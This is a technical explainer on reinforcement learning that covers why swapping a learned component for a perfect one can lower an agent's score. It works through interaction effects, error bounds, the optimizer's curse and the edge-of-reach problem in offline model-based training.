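# Why replacing one part of a learned agent with a perfect one can make it worse, and how to apportion blame among the parts

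## The parts of a learned agent and what replacing one is meant to show

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from experience to choose actions that bring it a high total of some numerical reward. Many agents consist of several learned parts, and when an agent performs badly, its builders want to know which part is at fault. A common test is to replace one part with an exact version and measure how much the score rises. Sometimes the score falls instead. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced an agent's learned dynamics of a simulated hopping robot with the true dynamics, and its score on one standard task dropped from 112.6 to 6.1.

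### States, rewards and values

The state *s* of a simulated walking robot consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the height and tilt of its torso. At each step the agent picks an action *a*, a set of torques for the joints, and the simulator returns the next state *s'* and a reward *r*, a single number. The reward might be forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and the episode might end if the robot falls. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. A real robot has only a partial and noisy view of its own state, a harder case that Murphy (2024) also covers in *Reinforcement Learning*. The simpler case, called a Markov decision process, is enough here. In it, the agent observes the full state, and what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

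What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

The next reward alone is a poor guide to action, since a walker that throws itself forward earns a high reward for a few steps and then falls. Most agents therefore learn a value function, an estimate of the return to come. V(s) is the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows its policy from there, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if it first takes action *a* in *s* and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that has Q can take the action with the highest value. V is less convenient because, as Murphy points out, the agent cannot choose an action from V alone; it also needs to know where each action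 leads. Both functions depend on the policy. For example, a posture halfway through a long stride has a high value only if the robot's policy can land the stride.

One way to learn Q is to let the episode run to its end, add up the rewards and move the estimate towards the total. The more usual way needs only a single step. After a transition from *s* to *s'*, the algorithm adjusts its estimate like this:

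Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

Here *a'* is the action the policy would take in *s'*, and η is a small step size. The update moves the estimate towards the target r + γQ(s',a'), which itself contains an estimate. This is called bootstrapping. Suppose Q(s,a) is 40, the reward is 1, Q(s',a') is 50 and η is 0.1. The target is then 50.5, and the estimate rises to 41.05. If Q(s',a') were wrongly 500, the target would be 496, and the same update would raise the estimate to 85.6.

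The update changes the value at *s* but only reads the value at *s'*. In most training data this does no harm, because the agent's next step begins at *s'*, so that state gets its own update and the estimates are based on rewards the agent actually received. But a state that appears in the data only as a destination never gets an update of its own. Its value is whatever the network outputs there, and updates that use this value spread any error to earlier states.

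### How the parts learn and act

Choosing the action with the highest Q is easy when there are four buttons but hard when the action is a set of continuous torques. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to choose the action. The actor is the policy, the value function is called the critic, and training alternates between them. First the critic takes the bootstrapped update above, with *a'* supplied by the current actor. Then the algorithm adjusts the actor to increase Q(s,π(s)), the critic's value for the actor's own choice.

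That second step includes no check against the environment. If the critic's value for some odd posture is too high, the actor shifts towards that posture, and the critic's next targets use the shifted actor's actions. Sims and colleagues describe the actor's step as an implicit maximum, which tends to select values that are too high.

An agent with only a policy and a value function is model-free. A model-based agent also learns a dynamics model, which predicts *s'* from *s* and *a*, such as where the legs and torso will be a fraction of a second after given torques are applied. It may also learn a reward model, which predicts *r*, though much of the literature leaves this out. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), for instance, assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so one of the agent's parts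 is exact from the start. The dynamics model is usually learned to reduce the number of steps the agent must take in the environment. Model-free methods may need a great many, and on a physical robot each step takes time and causes wear.

An agent can use a dynamics model while it trains or while it acts. Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, uses one during training. In the simplest version that Murphy gives, the agent takes one real step, updates Q from it and records the outcome in the model. Before the next real step, it revisits some past state-action pairs, uses the model to predict what followed each one, and applies the same Q update to these predicted transitions.

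Later systems keep the scheme but use neural networks for the parts. MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) uses an ensemble of networks as its dynamics model and an actor-critic method as its learner. To generate a rollout, it starts from a state in the stored data, uses the policy to choose an action and the model to predict the next state, and repeats this for *k* steps. Engineers usually keep *k* small because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. Dreamer trains its policy on trajectories imagined in a compressed internal representation. In all of these systems, the model is used only during training, and the policy alone chooses the robot's actions.

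Model-predictive control uses the model at the moment of acting. Here the agent has a planner, a search procedure that compares sequences of future actions. Leaving out the discount, it looks for the sequence that maximises

r̂(t) + r̂(t+1) + … + r̂(t+d) + V̂(s(t+d+1))

where the hats mark learned estimates. The dynamics model supplies the predicted states, the reward model scores them, and the value function stands in for everything beyond the last planned step. Without that last term, a planner that looks half a second ahead would have no reason not to pitch the robot onto its face. The agent carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, observes where the robot actually ended up, and plans again.

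The search can be crude. Random shooting draws many action sequences and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method draws sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, refits the distribution to the best few and repeats. Whatever the method, the planner keeps the sequence with the highest predicted total reward. That total can be high because the actions are good or because the model overestimates them. Model exploitation occurs when a planner or policy settles on actions that look good only because of the model's error.

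Some model-predictive controllers also have a learned policy, which proposes some of the candidate sequences; TD-MPC is one. An agent of that sort can contain all five of the components this subject deals with:

| Component | Input | Output | Exact replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | state and action | next state | the simulator |
| Reward model | state and action | reward | the reward formula in the simulator |
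| Value function | state, or state and action | expected return | the true return of some stated policy; seldom available |
| Policy | state | action | an optimal policy; seldom available |
| Planner | state, with access to the models and values | action | exhaustive search; feasible only in small problems |

The last column partly explains why the dynamics model is so often replaced, since a simulated benchmark already includes the exact version. Exact value functions are much harder to obtain. Wei and colleagues treat all value functions as estimates because nobody can obtain the true ones directly.

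The source of the data also matters. In online training, the agent keeps acting in the environment while it learns, which corrects many of its mistakes. If the critic overrates a certain lunge, the robot tries it and falls over, and the fall enters the data. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed set of transitions recorded under some other policy, so if the recordings don't include the lunge, the critic continues to overrate it. Model-based offline methods address this by fitting a dynamics model to the recordings, then training an actor and critic on short rollouts inside that model, so the agent can at least simulate the lunge. The agent in the hopping-robot experiment learned this way.

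### What an oracle swap is meant to show

An oracle component is an exact version of a learned component, and an oracle swap replaces the learned component with it. The swap follows the reasoning of a mechanic who installs a part known to be good and, if the engine then runs, concludes that the old part was at fault.

The argument for replacing a learned dynamics model with a perfect one starts from the intuition that better predictions of the environment should lead to better choices of action, which Wei and colleagues attribute to a large class of model-based methods. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives perhaps the plainest version of this argument. Value expansion methods use a few steps of model prediction to build the target for the value function. The simulator is the most accurate model that anyone could learn for this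 purpose. Using it leaves no model error to compound over those steps, so model error cannot be what limits the agent.

*Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) replaced the learned dynamics with a simulator on five standard control tasks, including simulated hopping, walking and running, to find out whether more accurate models could still improve results. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dong, Luo and Ma reran their planner with the true dynamics where it had brought little improvement, to see whether the learned dynamics were the cause. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) compares an oracle, a learned ensemble and a variant with no model, so that the gap between the first two can measure the harm done by model error.

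Some invented numbers make the inference concrete. Suppose the walker scores 60 with everything learned, and a perfect agent would score 100. Its builders substitute the simulator for the dynamics model and the score goes to 90. The change of 30 points is the swap-in effect of the dynamics model, and the ordinary reading is that the model accounted for 30 of the 40 missing points and the other parts for the remaining 10. Had the score stayed at 60, the same reading would have cleared the model and sent the builders to look at the value function or the planner. (The mirror-image test starts from an agent made entirely of oracles and puts one learned part back; the loss is that part's swap-out effect.)

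Now suppose the score falls to 20. The ordinary reading implies that the learned model is 40 points better than a perfect one, which is absurd as a claim about accuracy. The replacement is exact, so the mistake must be in inferring a part's accuracy from the change in score.

Attributing the whole change in score to the replaced part assumes that the other parts behave as they did before, a premise that papers seldom state. This premise can easily fail for the walker. Suppose the learned dynamics model wrongly predicts that any long stride ends in a fall. The planner then avoids long strides, so the value function never trains on the postures in the middle of one. The mistake makes the robot somewhat slower but does no other damage. When the simulator replaces the learned model, the planner finds that long strides are possible and begins to compare plans that end in mid-stride. For those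 postures, the value function returns estimates that training has never corrected. If some of these estimates are far too high, the planner picks the plans that lead to them, and the robot falls. The value function has the same weights as before, but it now has to evaluate different states. This is called induced distribution shift, in which replacing one component changes the states and actions that another has to handle.

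In ordinary software, too, modules can each pass their own tests but fail when combined. Wei and colleagues mention automated vehicles, where one team typically develops the module that forecasts other road users' paths separately from the module that controls the car. An oracle swap can mislead in the same way, because the new part is known to be perfect only in isolation, yet the performance of the combination is treated as evidence about that part alone. The effects of replacing the parts one at a time therefore need not add up to the effect of replacing them together.

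How the premise fails depends on when the replacement happens. In a frozen swap, every other component keeps its trained weights. The planner that Dong and colleagues built allows such a swap because it runs only at test time, on top of a Q-function that has already been trained. Replacing the planner's learned dynamics with the true ones leaves the Q-function unchanged. The long-stride example is also a frozen swap. Because the other components cannot adapt, they respond to the new states using what they learned under the old model, including any behavior that compensated for its errors. If the old model understated how far a given torque moves the leg, a policy trained on its predictions will push too hard once the predictions are right.

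In a retrained swap, the oracle goes in before or during training, and the other components learn alongside it. They can adjust to it, and the walker's value function might well learn what a long stride is worth. But the swap also changes the other components' training data and bootstrapped targets, so the builders end up comparing two agents that differ in every learned part. Retraining usually doesn't change the rollout length, step size and other settings, which were chosen with the learned model in mind.

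The two kinds of swap suit different decisions. Deciding whether to install a better dynamics model in a finished robot requires the frozen result, while deciding whether to spend the next year on better dynamics models requires the retrained one. A good outcome in either is weak evidence about the other. The value expansion studies used the simulator during training, and so did Sims and colleagues. Their policy and value function started from random weights and learned from rollouts in the true dynamics, so the agent that scored 6.1 had never trained on an inaccurate model.

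## Why component errors do not add up

### Additive blame

The mechanic's reasoning amounts to an equation. Write f(S) for the agent's score when the components in the set S are exact and the others are learned. An agent with a dynamics model D and a value function V comes in four versions, with scores f(none), f(D), f(V) and f(DV). Blame is additive if each component has one fixed amount, c, such that

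f(S) = f(none) + the sum of c over the components in S

If blame is additive, a component is worth the same number of points whichever other components are learned or oracle. The dynamics model's swap-in effect, f(D) − f(none), therefore equals its swap-out effect, f(DV) − f(V), and the components' effects sum to the whole gap between the all-learned and the all-oracle agent. An agent with five components has 32 versions, and its builders could predict all 32 scores after measuring six.

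For two components, a single number tests the assumption:

interaction = f(DV) − f(D) − f(V) + f(none)

If component errors added up, the interaction would be zero. The interaction also equals the swap-out effect minus the swap-in effect, for either component. If it is positive, the score change from using both exact components is greater than the sum of the changes from swapping in each alone. If it is negative, the combined change is less than that sum, because the components partly do the same job. Suppose the walker scores 60 with everything learned, 80 with exact values, 100 with exact dynamics and 100 with both. The separate swaps add 20 and 40 points, but using both adds only 40, so the interaction is −20. This may be because a planner that can search the true dynamics to the end of the episode does not need a value function.

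### Three actions and two components

A perfect component can do harm even when an agent makes only one decision. In this example, action A leads to state x, worth 5, action B leads to y, worth 3, and action C leads to z, worth 0. The learned dynamics model predicts the result of B correctly, but predicts that A and C both lead to a familiar state w, worth 1. The learned value function is correct at w, x and y, but outputs 10 at z, which never appeared in training. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value.

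| Exact components | Predicted value of A | Predicted value of B | Predicted value of C | Choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 | 1 | B | 3 |
| dynamics | 5 | 3 | 10 | C | 0 |
| values | 1 | 3 | 1 | B | 3 |
| both | 5 | 3 | 0 | A | 5 |

The all-learned agent scores 2 points lower than the all-oracle one. The swap-in effects are −3 for the dynamics and 0 for the values, which sum to −3. The swap-out effects are 2 for the dynamics and 5 for the values, which sum to 7. The interaction is 5 − 0 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is larger than the 2-point gap.

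A team that ran only the swap-in tests would leave the dynamics model alone and conclude that the value function is harmless. If it ran the swap-out tests instead, it would put most of the blame on the value function. Testing each component by itself would not help either. On the training states, the value function has no error and the dynamics model is wrong about two actions out of three, so the obvious repair is to replace the dynamics model with a perfect one, which lowers the return from 3 to 0.

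Partial repairs are just as erratic. If the builders correct the prediction for A and leave C alone, the predicted values become 5, 3 and 1, and the agent earns the full 5. If they correct C first, it earns 0. As the number of correct predictions rises from one to three, the return is therefore 3, 5, 0 if A is corrected first, and 3, 0, 0 if C is.

The interaction between dynamics and values persists under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. Exact dynamics lower the return when the values are learned and raise it when the values are exact, and such a rescaling preserves both effects. By contrast, a ceiling on the scores can produce an interaction that a different unit of measurement would remove.

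The order of replacement matters as well. Installing exact dynamics and then exact values changes the return by −3 and then +5; in the opposite order the changes are 0 and +2. (Averaging a component's effect over all orders gives its Shapley share, which a later section applies to language-model agents.)

All of these are frozen swaps. If the agent relearns its values under the exact dynamics, it tries C, finds nothing at z and lowers the value from 10 to 0. It then chooses A and earns 5. Exact dynamics lower the agent's earnings by 3 in the frozen swap and raise them by 2 in the retrained one.

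### Error times value times visitation

A walking robot makes hundreds of decisions in an episode, and an error in one of them changes where the next ones start. The standard result for this longer case is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to Kearns and Singh. The lemma compares the return of one policy in two environments, the true one and the modelled one. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. Then the policy's value in the model differs from its true value by at most

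ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / [2(1 − γ)²]

This looks like additive blame, with one term for the reward model and one for the dynamics. But it is only an upper limit. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the equality behind it for the case where the reward function is known. Write P for the true next-state probabilities, P̂ for the model's, and W(s') for the value the policy would have from s' if the model were the real world. Then

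return in the model − true return = γ/(1 − γ) × average over visited (s,a) of Σ [P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] W(s')

where the sum runs over next states *s'*. The average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the true environment, with later visits discounted.

The proof replaces modelled steps with real ones, one at a time. For each *t*, the policy runs in the true environment for *t* steps and in the model from then on. When *t* is zero, the return is the model's return, and as *t* grows, it approaches the true return. Going from *t* to *t* + 1 changes only one transition, so the return changes by the difference between the modelled and the true next-state probabilities, weighted by W and discounted. Adding up these changes over all *t* gives the identity.

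A dynamics model's error changes the predicted return in proportion to how wrong the model is, how much the states it confuses differ in value, and how often the policy encounters the error. Suppose γ = 0.99 and, for an action that makes up 2 per cent of the discounted visits, the model moves a tenth of the probability from a state worth 40 to one worth 60. With γ/(1 − γ) = 99, the error adds 99 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 20, or about 4 points, to the predicted return. If both states were worth 40, it would add nothing. If the policy took the action ten times as often and the values stayed the same, the error would add about 40 points without any change to the dynamics model. The effect of replacing the model with a perfect one therefore depends on the policy and the state values as well as on the model's error.

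The value factor also explains why a model with a small prediction error can still be bad. Engineers commonly train a dynamics model to reduce the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. As Jiang points out, a small distance guarantees a small error in return if the value function is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. A walker's value function is not always smooth, because a centimetre's difference in the height of a foot can turn a clean step into a fall.

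When the reward model is also learned, the identity has an additional term for its error. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a version in which this error is averaged over the same visited states. Anything that changes which states the policy visits therefore changes how much the mistakes of both the reward model and the dynamics model matter.

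A planner that relies on a learned value function multiplies errors more directly. Write PV for the average true value of the next state, and P̂V̂ for the planner's estimate of it from learned dynamics and learned values. Then

P̂V̂ − PV = (P̂ − P)V + P(V̂ − V) + (P̂ − P)(V̂ − V)

The last term is the product of the two errors. For action C in the example, the dynamics error contributes 1, because the model predicts a state worth 1 instead of one worth 0. The value error contributes 10, but the product contributes −10, because the planner never uses the estimated value of z when the model predicts the wrong state. The total error is therefore 1. Exact dynamics remove both terms that contain P̂ − P, the 1 and the −10, and leave an error of 10.

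*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) splits the same kind of error into two parts, for a system that simulates the outcome of an action and then scores it with a learned evaluator. The first part is the simulator's error, measured with the true scores. The second is the evaluator's error, averaged over the states that the simulator produces. For action C, these parts are 1 and 0 with the learned simulator, and 0 and 10 with an exact one. So even with only two terms, replacing the simulator changes the term attributed to the evaluator.

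### Why an additive bound allows a lower score

Theorems with one term per component exist for whole agents as well. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, consider an agent that plans H steps ahead and relies on a value function beyond that. They prove that its return falls short of the optimum by at most

2/(1 − γ^H) × [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v]

Here C grows with the error of the dynamics model, ε_p is the planner's own shortfall, and ε_v is the value function's largest error in any state. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates the bound for a more recent planner.

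Exact dynamics set C to zero and lower the bound, but the return can still fall. The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so the actual loss can rise while the limit comes down. For example, the term ε_v is the value function's worst error over all states, so it accounts for the error at z even when the learned dynamics never lead the planner there.

A similar bound holds for the three-action example. An agent that picks the action with the highest prediction loses at most twice the largest prediction error, since it may underrate the best action by that much and overrate another by the same amount. The dynamics model's errors shift a prediction by at most 4, at action A, and the value function's errors shift one by at most 10.

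| Exact components | Upper limit on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 × (4 + 10) = 28 | 2 |
| dynamics | 2 × 10 = 20 | 5 |
| values | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The limits are additive, and each agent's loss stays within its limit. Making the dynamics exact lowers the limit from 28 to 20 but raises the loss from 2 to 5. The bound guarantees that the loss is small when both errors are small everywhere, and that it disappears once both components are exact. It does not guarantee that correcting only one component reduces the loss.

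Some researchers nonetheless offer such bounds as a way to apportion blame. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound with separate terms for dynamics error and reward error to address how much each contributes to a gap in return. The bound applies to a fixed policy in deterministic environments where small differences between states do not grow too fast. It held in all 525 test configurations, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap. Because the bound is so loose, the dynamics model's share of it may be very different from its share of the gap.

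Their other experiments suggest why the bound is loose. It relies on constants that describe how sharply the dynamics and rewards can respond to a small change anywhere. When Timor and colleagues used these constants to predict the best ratio of dynamics data to reward data for a set of linear control problems, the prediction was typically too high by a factor of almost 2,000. When they instead used sensitivities measured from the policy's actual value function, the typical error on nonlinear test functions dropped to around 5 per cent. So separate terms can be informative when they describe the actual agent. But measuring these sensitivities requires evaluating the policy under deliberately perturbed models, which Timor and colleagues concede may be impractical at scale.

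The worst case itself is not even additive. Lobel and Parr trace the looseness of the original lemma to its usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their replacement is the smallest bound possible under the lemma's assumptions:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / [1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)]

With γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. A reward error of 0.5 alone can shift the value by up to 50, and a transition error of 0.02 alone by up to 49.7. Together they can shift it by up to 74.9, which is less than the sum of 99.7. The original lemma allows a shift of 149, which is no restriction because it exceeds the maximum value of 100. The two errors overlap because, in the worst case, a model that has drifted into the wrong state already predicts zero reward there, so an error in the reward model cannot lower the prediction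 further.

### How a maximum finds the errors

The simulation lemma holds the policy fixed, but a planner chooses among action sequences using the estimates that contain the errors. Choosing this way adds a bias even when each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate.

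In the simplest case, three options are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate is the true value plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each is right on average. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, because choosing the highest favours estimates that came out too high. Whoever takes that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With 30 options the expected shortfall is about 2, and with 1,000, a plausible number of candidate sequences for a planner, it is about 3.2.

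The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because noise then determines the choice less often. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). At three standard deviations, it is 0.07.

An option can be worth less than the agent estimated and still be as good as the alternatives. If three options are all worth 0, the agent loses no return whichever it picks. It loses return when the worse options also have noisier estimates, which is often the case in a learned agent because the estimates are worst where there is little training data.

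Suppose one action sequence is worth 3 and the agent knows it exactly. The alternatives are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. With one alternative, its estimate exceeds 3 about 7 per cent of the time. If the planner considers ten alternatives, at least one of them exceeds 3 half the time, and with a hundred this is almost certain. A more thorough planner, using the same models and values, therefore drives the expected return from 2.8 down to nearly 0. (Experiments that measure this kind of model exploitation come later.)

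The three-action example has the same asymmetry. If the value function had given z a value of −10 instead of 10, the error would have been just as large, but the agent with exact dynamics would have chosen A and earned 5. If the two errors were equally likely, the estimate at z would be right on average. With exact dynamics, the agent would then earn 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it earns with the wrong dynamics.

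### Three mechanisms

A perfect component can expose the other components' errors through masking, induced distribution shift and selection. These mechanisms often occur together, but each can occur alone, and each needs a different fix.

Masking means that two errors together do less harm than one of them would alone. It can happen without unfamiliar states or a search. Suppose the dynamics model predicts that a stride will end in a posture worth 4 points less than the true one, and the value function overrates both postures by 4. The errors cancel, so the stride's estimated value is right. Correcting only one component would make the estimate off by 4. One error can also keep the other from having any effect, as the faulty prediction for C does with the value of z. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that a model with large errors may still yield a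 good policy if the policy never visits the states where those errors occur.

Under induced distribution shift, the agent encounters a component's existing errors more often. In the identity above, the visitation changes while the model's error at each state stays the same. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this happens in ordinary training. As the policy improves under the learned model, it moves towards states where that model may be inaccurate. Their bound on the agent's loss includes terms for the planning error, the model's error on the states the current policy visits, and the difference between how the best possible policy would behave in the model and in reality. More data and computation can shrink the first two, but the last can stay large because the current policy may never collect data where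 the best one would go.

Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which a model's own predictions cause the shift. In a simple game called Shooter, the agent moves a spaceship and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side. The model predicts the next screen from the current one alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. The agent can hit the targets without aiming at the bullseyes, so mistakes about their position should do little harm. But the wrong prediction produces a screen that the game could never show. Predicting from that screen leads to more mistakes, and within a few steps the targets start to vanish. This model has the lowest one-step error it could have. Talvitie shows another model that makes the same mistakes on real screens but gives sensible predictions from impossible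 ones, and it is useful for planning. Replacing a short-sighted planner with one that looks further ahead would therefore do more damage with the first model, even though both models score the same on the usual accuracy test.

Picking the candidate with the highest estimate favors overestimates even in familiar states. A planner that draws 1,000 candidate sequences instead of 10 from the same distribution meets the same sorts of states and errors. But if the candidates are equally good and their estimates have independent noise, the winner's overestimate rises from about 1.5 standard deviations to 3.2. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly point out that even when a model is accurate nearly everywhere, an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where the model is wrong.

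In the three-action example, the wrong dynamics hide the error at z. Exact dynamics bring z into the comparison, and the agent then selects it because the error makes its value too high. Removing the selection is enough to prevent the harm, since an agent that chose among the three actions at random would earn 8/3 on average whichever components were exact. Training that corrected the value of z would also be enough, which is why relearning the values raised the return to 5. That repair fails if the training rollouts reach z only as their last state, because the value of z is then never updated.

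## True dynamics in offline training

The hopping robot did badly even though it had trained on the true dynamics from the start. Sims and colleagues attribute its failure to how offline model-based methods generate their training data and to a correction these methods add to the dynamics model.

### The shared procedure

Offline model-based methods apply the MBPO scheme to a fixed set of recordings. The ensemble learns to predict both the next state and the reward, and the actor and critic train on a mixture of *k*-step rollouts and recordings. Sims and colleagues tried *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 in tasks where episodes last up to 1,000 steps.

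In this bare form the procedure performs badly. The usual diagnosis has been model exploitation, and the usual remedy is to lower the predicted reward wherever the model is unsure:

r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in u: MOPO uses the largest spread that any ensemble member predicts for its own output, MOReL uses the largest disagreement between two members, and MOBILE uses the standard deviation across all members. The members make similar predictions near the recordings because they all learned from the same data, but their predictions diverge farther away, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the recordings.

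If model error were the only problem, a perfect model would make the penalty unnecessary, and the procedure would amount to ordinary online training.

### What the swap changed

To test this, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator. They used recordings from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark in which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The "medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, the "mixed" ones from all of that policy's training up to that point, and the "medium-expert" ones from both the half-trained policy and an expert. The scores below are averages over six training runs with MOBILE, then one of the strongest methods.

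| Recordings | Learned dynamics | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The average falls from 96.7 to 38.5. (The first true-dynamics score may be a misprint. It matches the one below it down to the standard deviation, and the 7 per cent drop that the paper reports for that row would put it near 69. The average would hardly move.)

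The swap also removed the penalty. A simulator's predictions have no uncertainty, so u is zero everywhere and the penalty is zero for any λ. MOBILE, MOPO and MOReL then become the same unpenalised procedure, which is why the right-hand column applies to all three. The table therefore compares a learned model with a penalty to a perfect model without one, and on these numbers alone, either change could have caused the collapse.

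### States that rollouts reach too late

With the true dynamics in place, the only remaining difference Sims and colleagues see from online training, which works well on these robots, is that rollouts stop after *k* steps instead of running for whole episodes. So they looked for a problem caused by stopping early.

Take *k* = 3 and two rollouts, each starting from a state in the recordings:

A → B → C → D

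E → A → B → C

Each arrow produces one update:

| Value that the update changes | Value that the update reads |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C |
| C | D |
| E | A |

C comes last in the second rollout, but this does no harm, because the first rollout passes through C with a step to spare and so updates it. D appears only in the right-hand column. If no policy can get from any recorded state to D in fewer than three steps, D will never appear on the left, however many rollouts the algorithm generates. It is then an edge-of-reach state: some policy reaches it at step *k*, and no policy reaches it sooner. (For models with random outcomes, "no policy reaches it" becomes "no policy reaches it with more than a tiny probability".)

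Nothing corrects the network's estimate of D's value. Suppose D is worth 50 and the network outputs 500. With γ = 0.99, C's target is too high by 0.99 × 450, or about 446. B's error is then about 441 and A's about 437. Sims and colleagues prove that, in general, an error of ε at the end of a *k*-step rollout contributes γ^(k−t)ε to the estimate at step *t*. At γ = 0.99, discounting hardly reduces the error over a few steps.

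The actor then adjusts the policy to head for D. An online agent would continue from D and learn its value, but here the rollout ends when it reaches D.

A fixed error of 450 would mislead the policy, but the values would not grow without limit. For that there has to be feedback, and a simple calculation shows how little it takes. One network produces all the values, so training that raises the value of C tends to raise the output at states like D as well, and the actor keeps searching for the edge state with the highest value. Suppose it can always find one that the network rates 2 per cent above C. Each round of updates then gives

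Q(C) ← r + 0.99 × 1.02 × Q(C) = r + 1.0098 Q(C)

This never settles. Even with no reward at all, the value doubles about every 71 rounds.

This happens only if edge-of-reach states exist and the policy visits them. Such states are likely to exist when rollouts are much shorter than episodes and the recordings cover only some of the states. The policy does visit them, because the actor searches for high values. These conditions may help to explain why HalfCheetah was mostly unaffected. For their own method, described below, Sims and colleagues chose five-step rollouts for HalfCheetah and one-step rollouts for the Hopper and Walker2d recordings in the table. When a rollout lasts one step, every state it reaches outside the recordings is an edge-of-reach state.

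### Separating the causes

On the Walker2d medium-expert recordings, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the simulator's in varying proportions to make them more accurate, and with a random model's to make them less accurate. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned λ over a range from 1 to 200. So the failure is not just an artifact of plugging in a simulator. But blending cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the penalty, because mixing in the simulator's predictions also shrinks the disagreement on which the penalty depends.

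A better comparison keeps the learned model and removes only the penalty. This agent also performed poorly on the same recordings, and its Q-values grew exponentially to beyond 10¹⁰. Sims and colleagues note similar trends on other D4RL recordings. An agent with short rollouts and no penalty therefore collapses with either the learned or the perfect model, so most of the damage in the table must come from losing the penalty.

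This leaves open what the penalty had been protecting against. If it was model exploitation, the policy should have been collecting inflated rewards inside the model, but inflated rewards cannot explain the explosion in Q-values. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward of r per step is worth 100r in total, so a Q-value of 10¹⁰ would need rewards of about 10⁸. The rewards in the rollouts averaged 4.89 on HalfCheetah medium, 2.37 on Hopper mixed and 3.96 on Walker2d medium-expert, close to the true rewards of 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96. Wrong next states could still contribute, since a model might predict an ordinary reward for a step that ends in an impossible posture.

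To exclude model error, Sims and colleagues built a task in which a point moves around a plane. The action is a displacement, so the next state is s + a, and the agent trains on these exact dynamics. Rollouts start in a square around the origin and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The agent improved for about 25 epochs. Its policy then began to move toward places where it had no data, and after about 160 epochs its rollouts were reaching edge-of-reach states. The Q-values then grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of reward.

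They then repeated the training and supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. This changed 0.4 per cent of the states that the agent met, but restored learning. (This report discusses corrections restricted to certain states more generally later, with the other ablation designs.) This experiment gives the paper's most direct evidence of cause, because the dynamics, rollout length and learning algorithm stayed the same. It is also the least like work on a walking robot, where nobody has the correct values to supply.

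### A repair in the value function

Since the errors are in the value function, Sims and colleagues moved the correction there. Their method, Reach-Aware Value Learning or RAVL, drops the penalty on the dynamics and trains N value functions side by side. Each one uses the lowest of their estimates in its target:

Qⁿ(s,a) ← r + γ min over i of Qⁱ(s',π(s'))

The value functions start from different random weights. Where they receive updates, they come to agree, so taking the minimum lowers the target only slightly. If three of them output 48, 50 and 51, the target uses 48. At an edge-of-reach state they might output 20, 60 and 500, and the target uses 20. An extra term in the training loss keeps the value functions from becoming too similar. Ten value functions were enough for every set of recordings except Hopper medium-expert, which needed 30.

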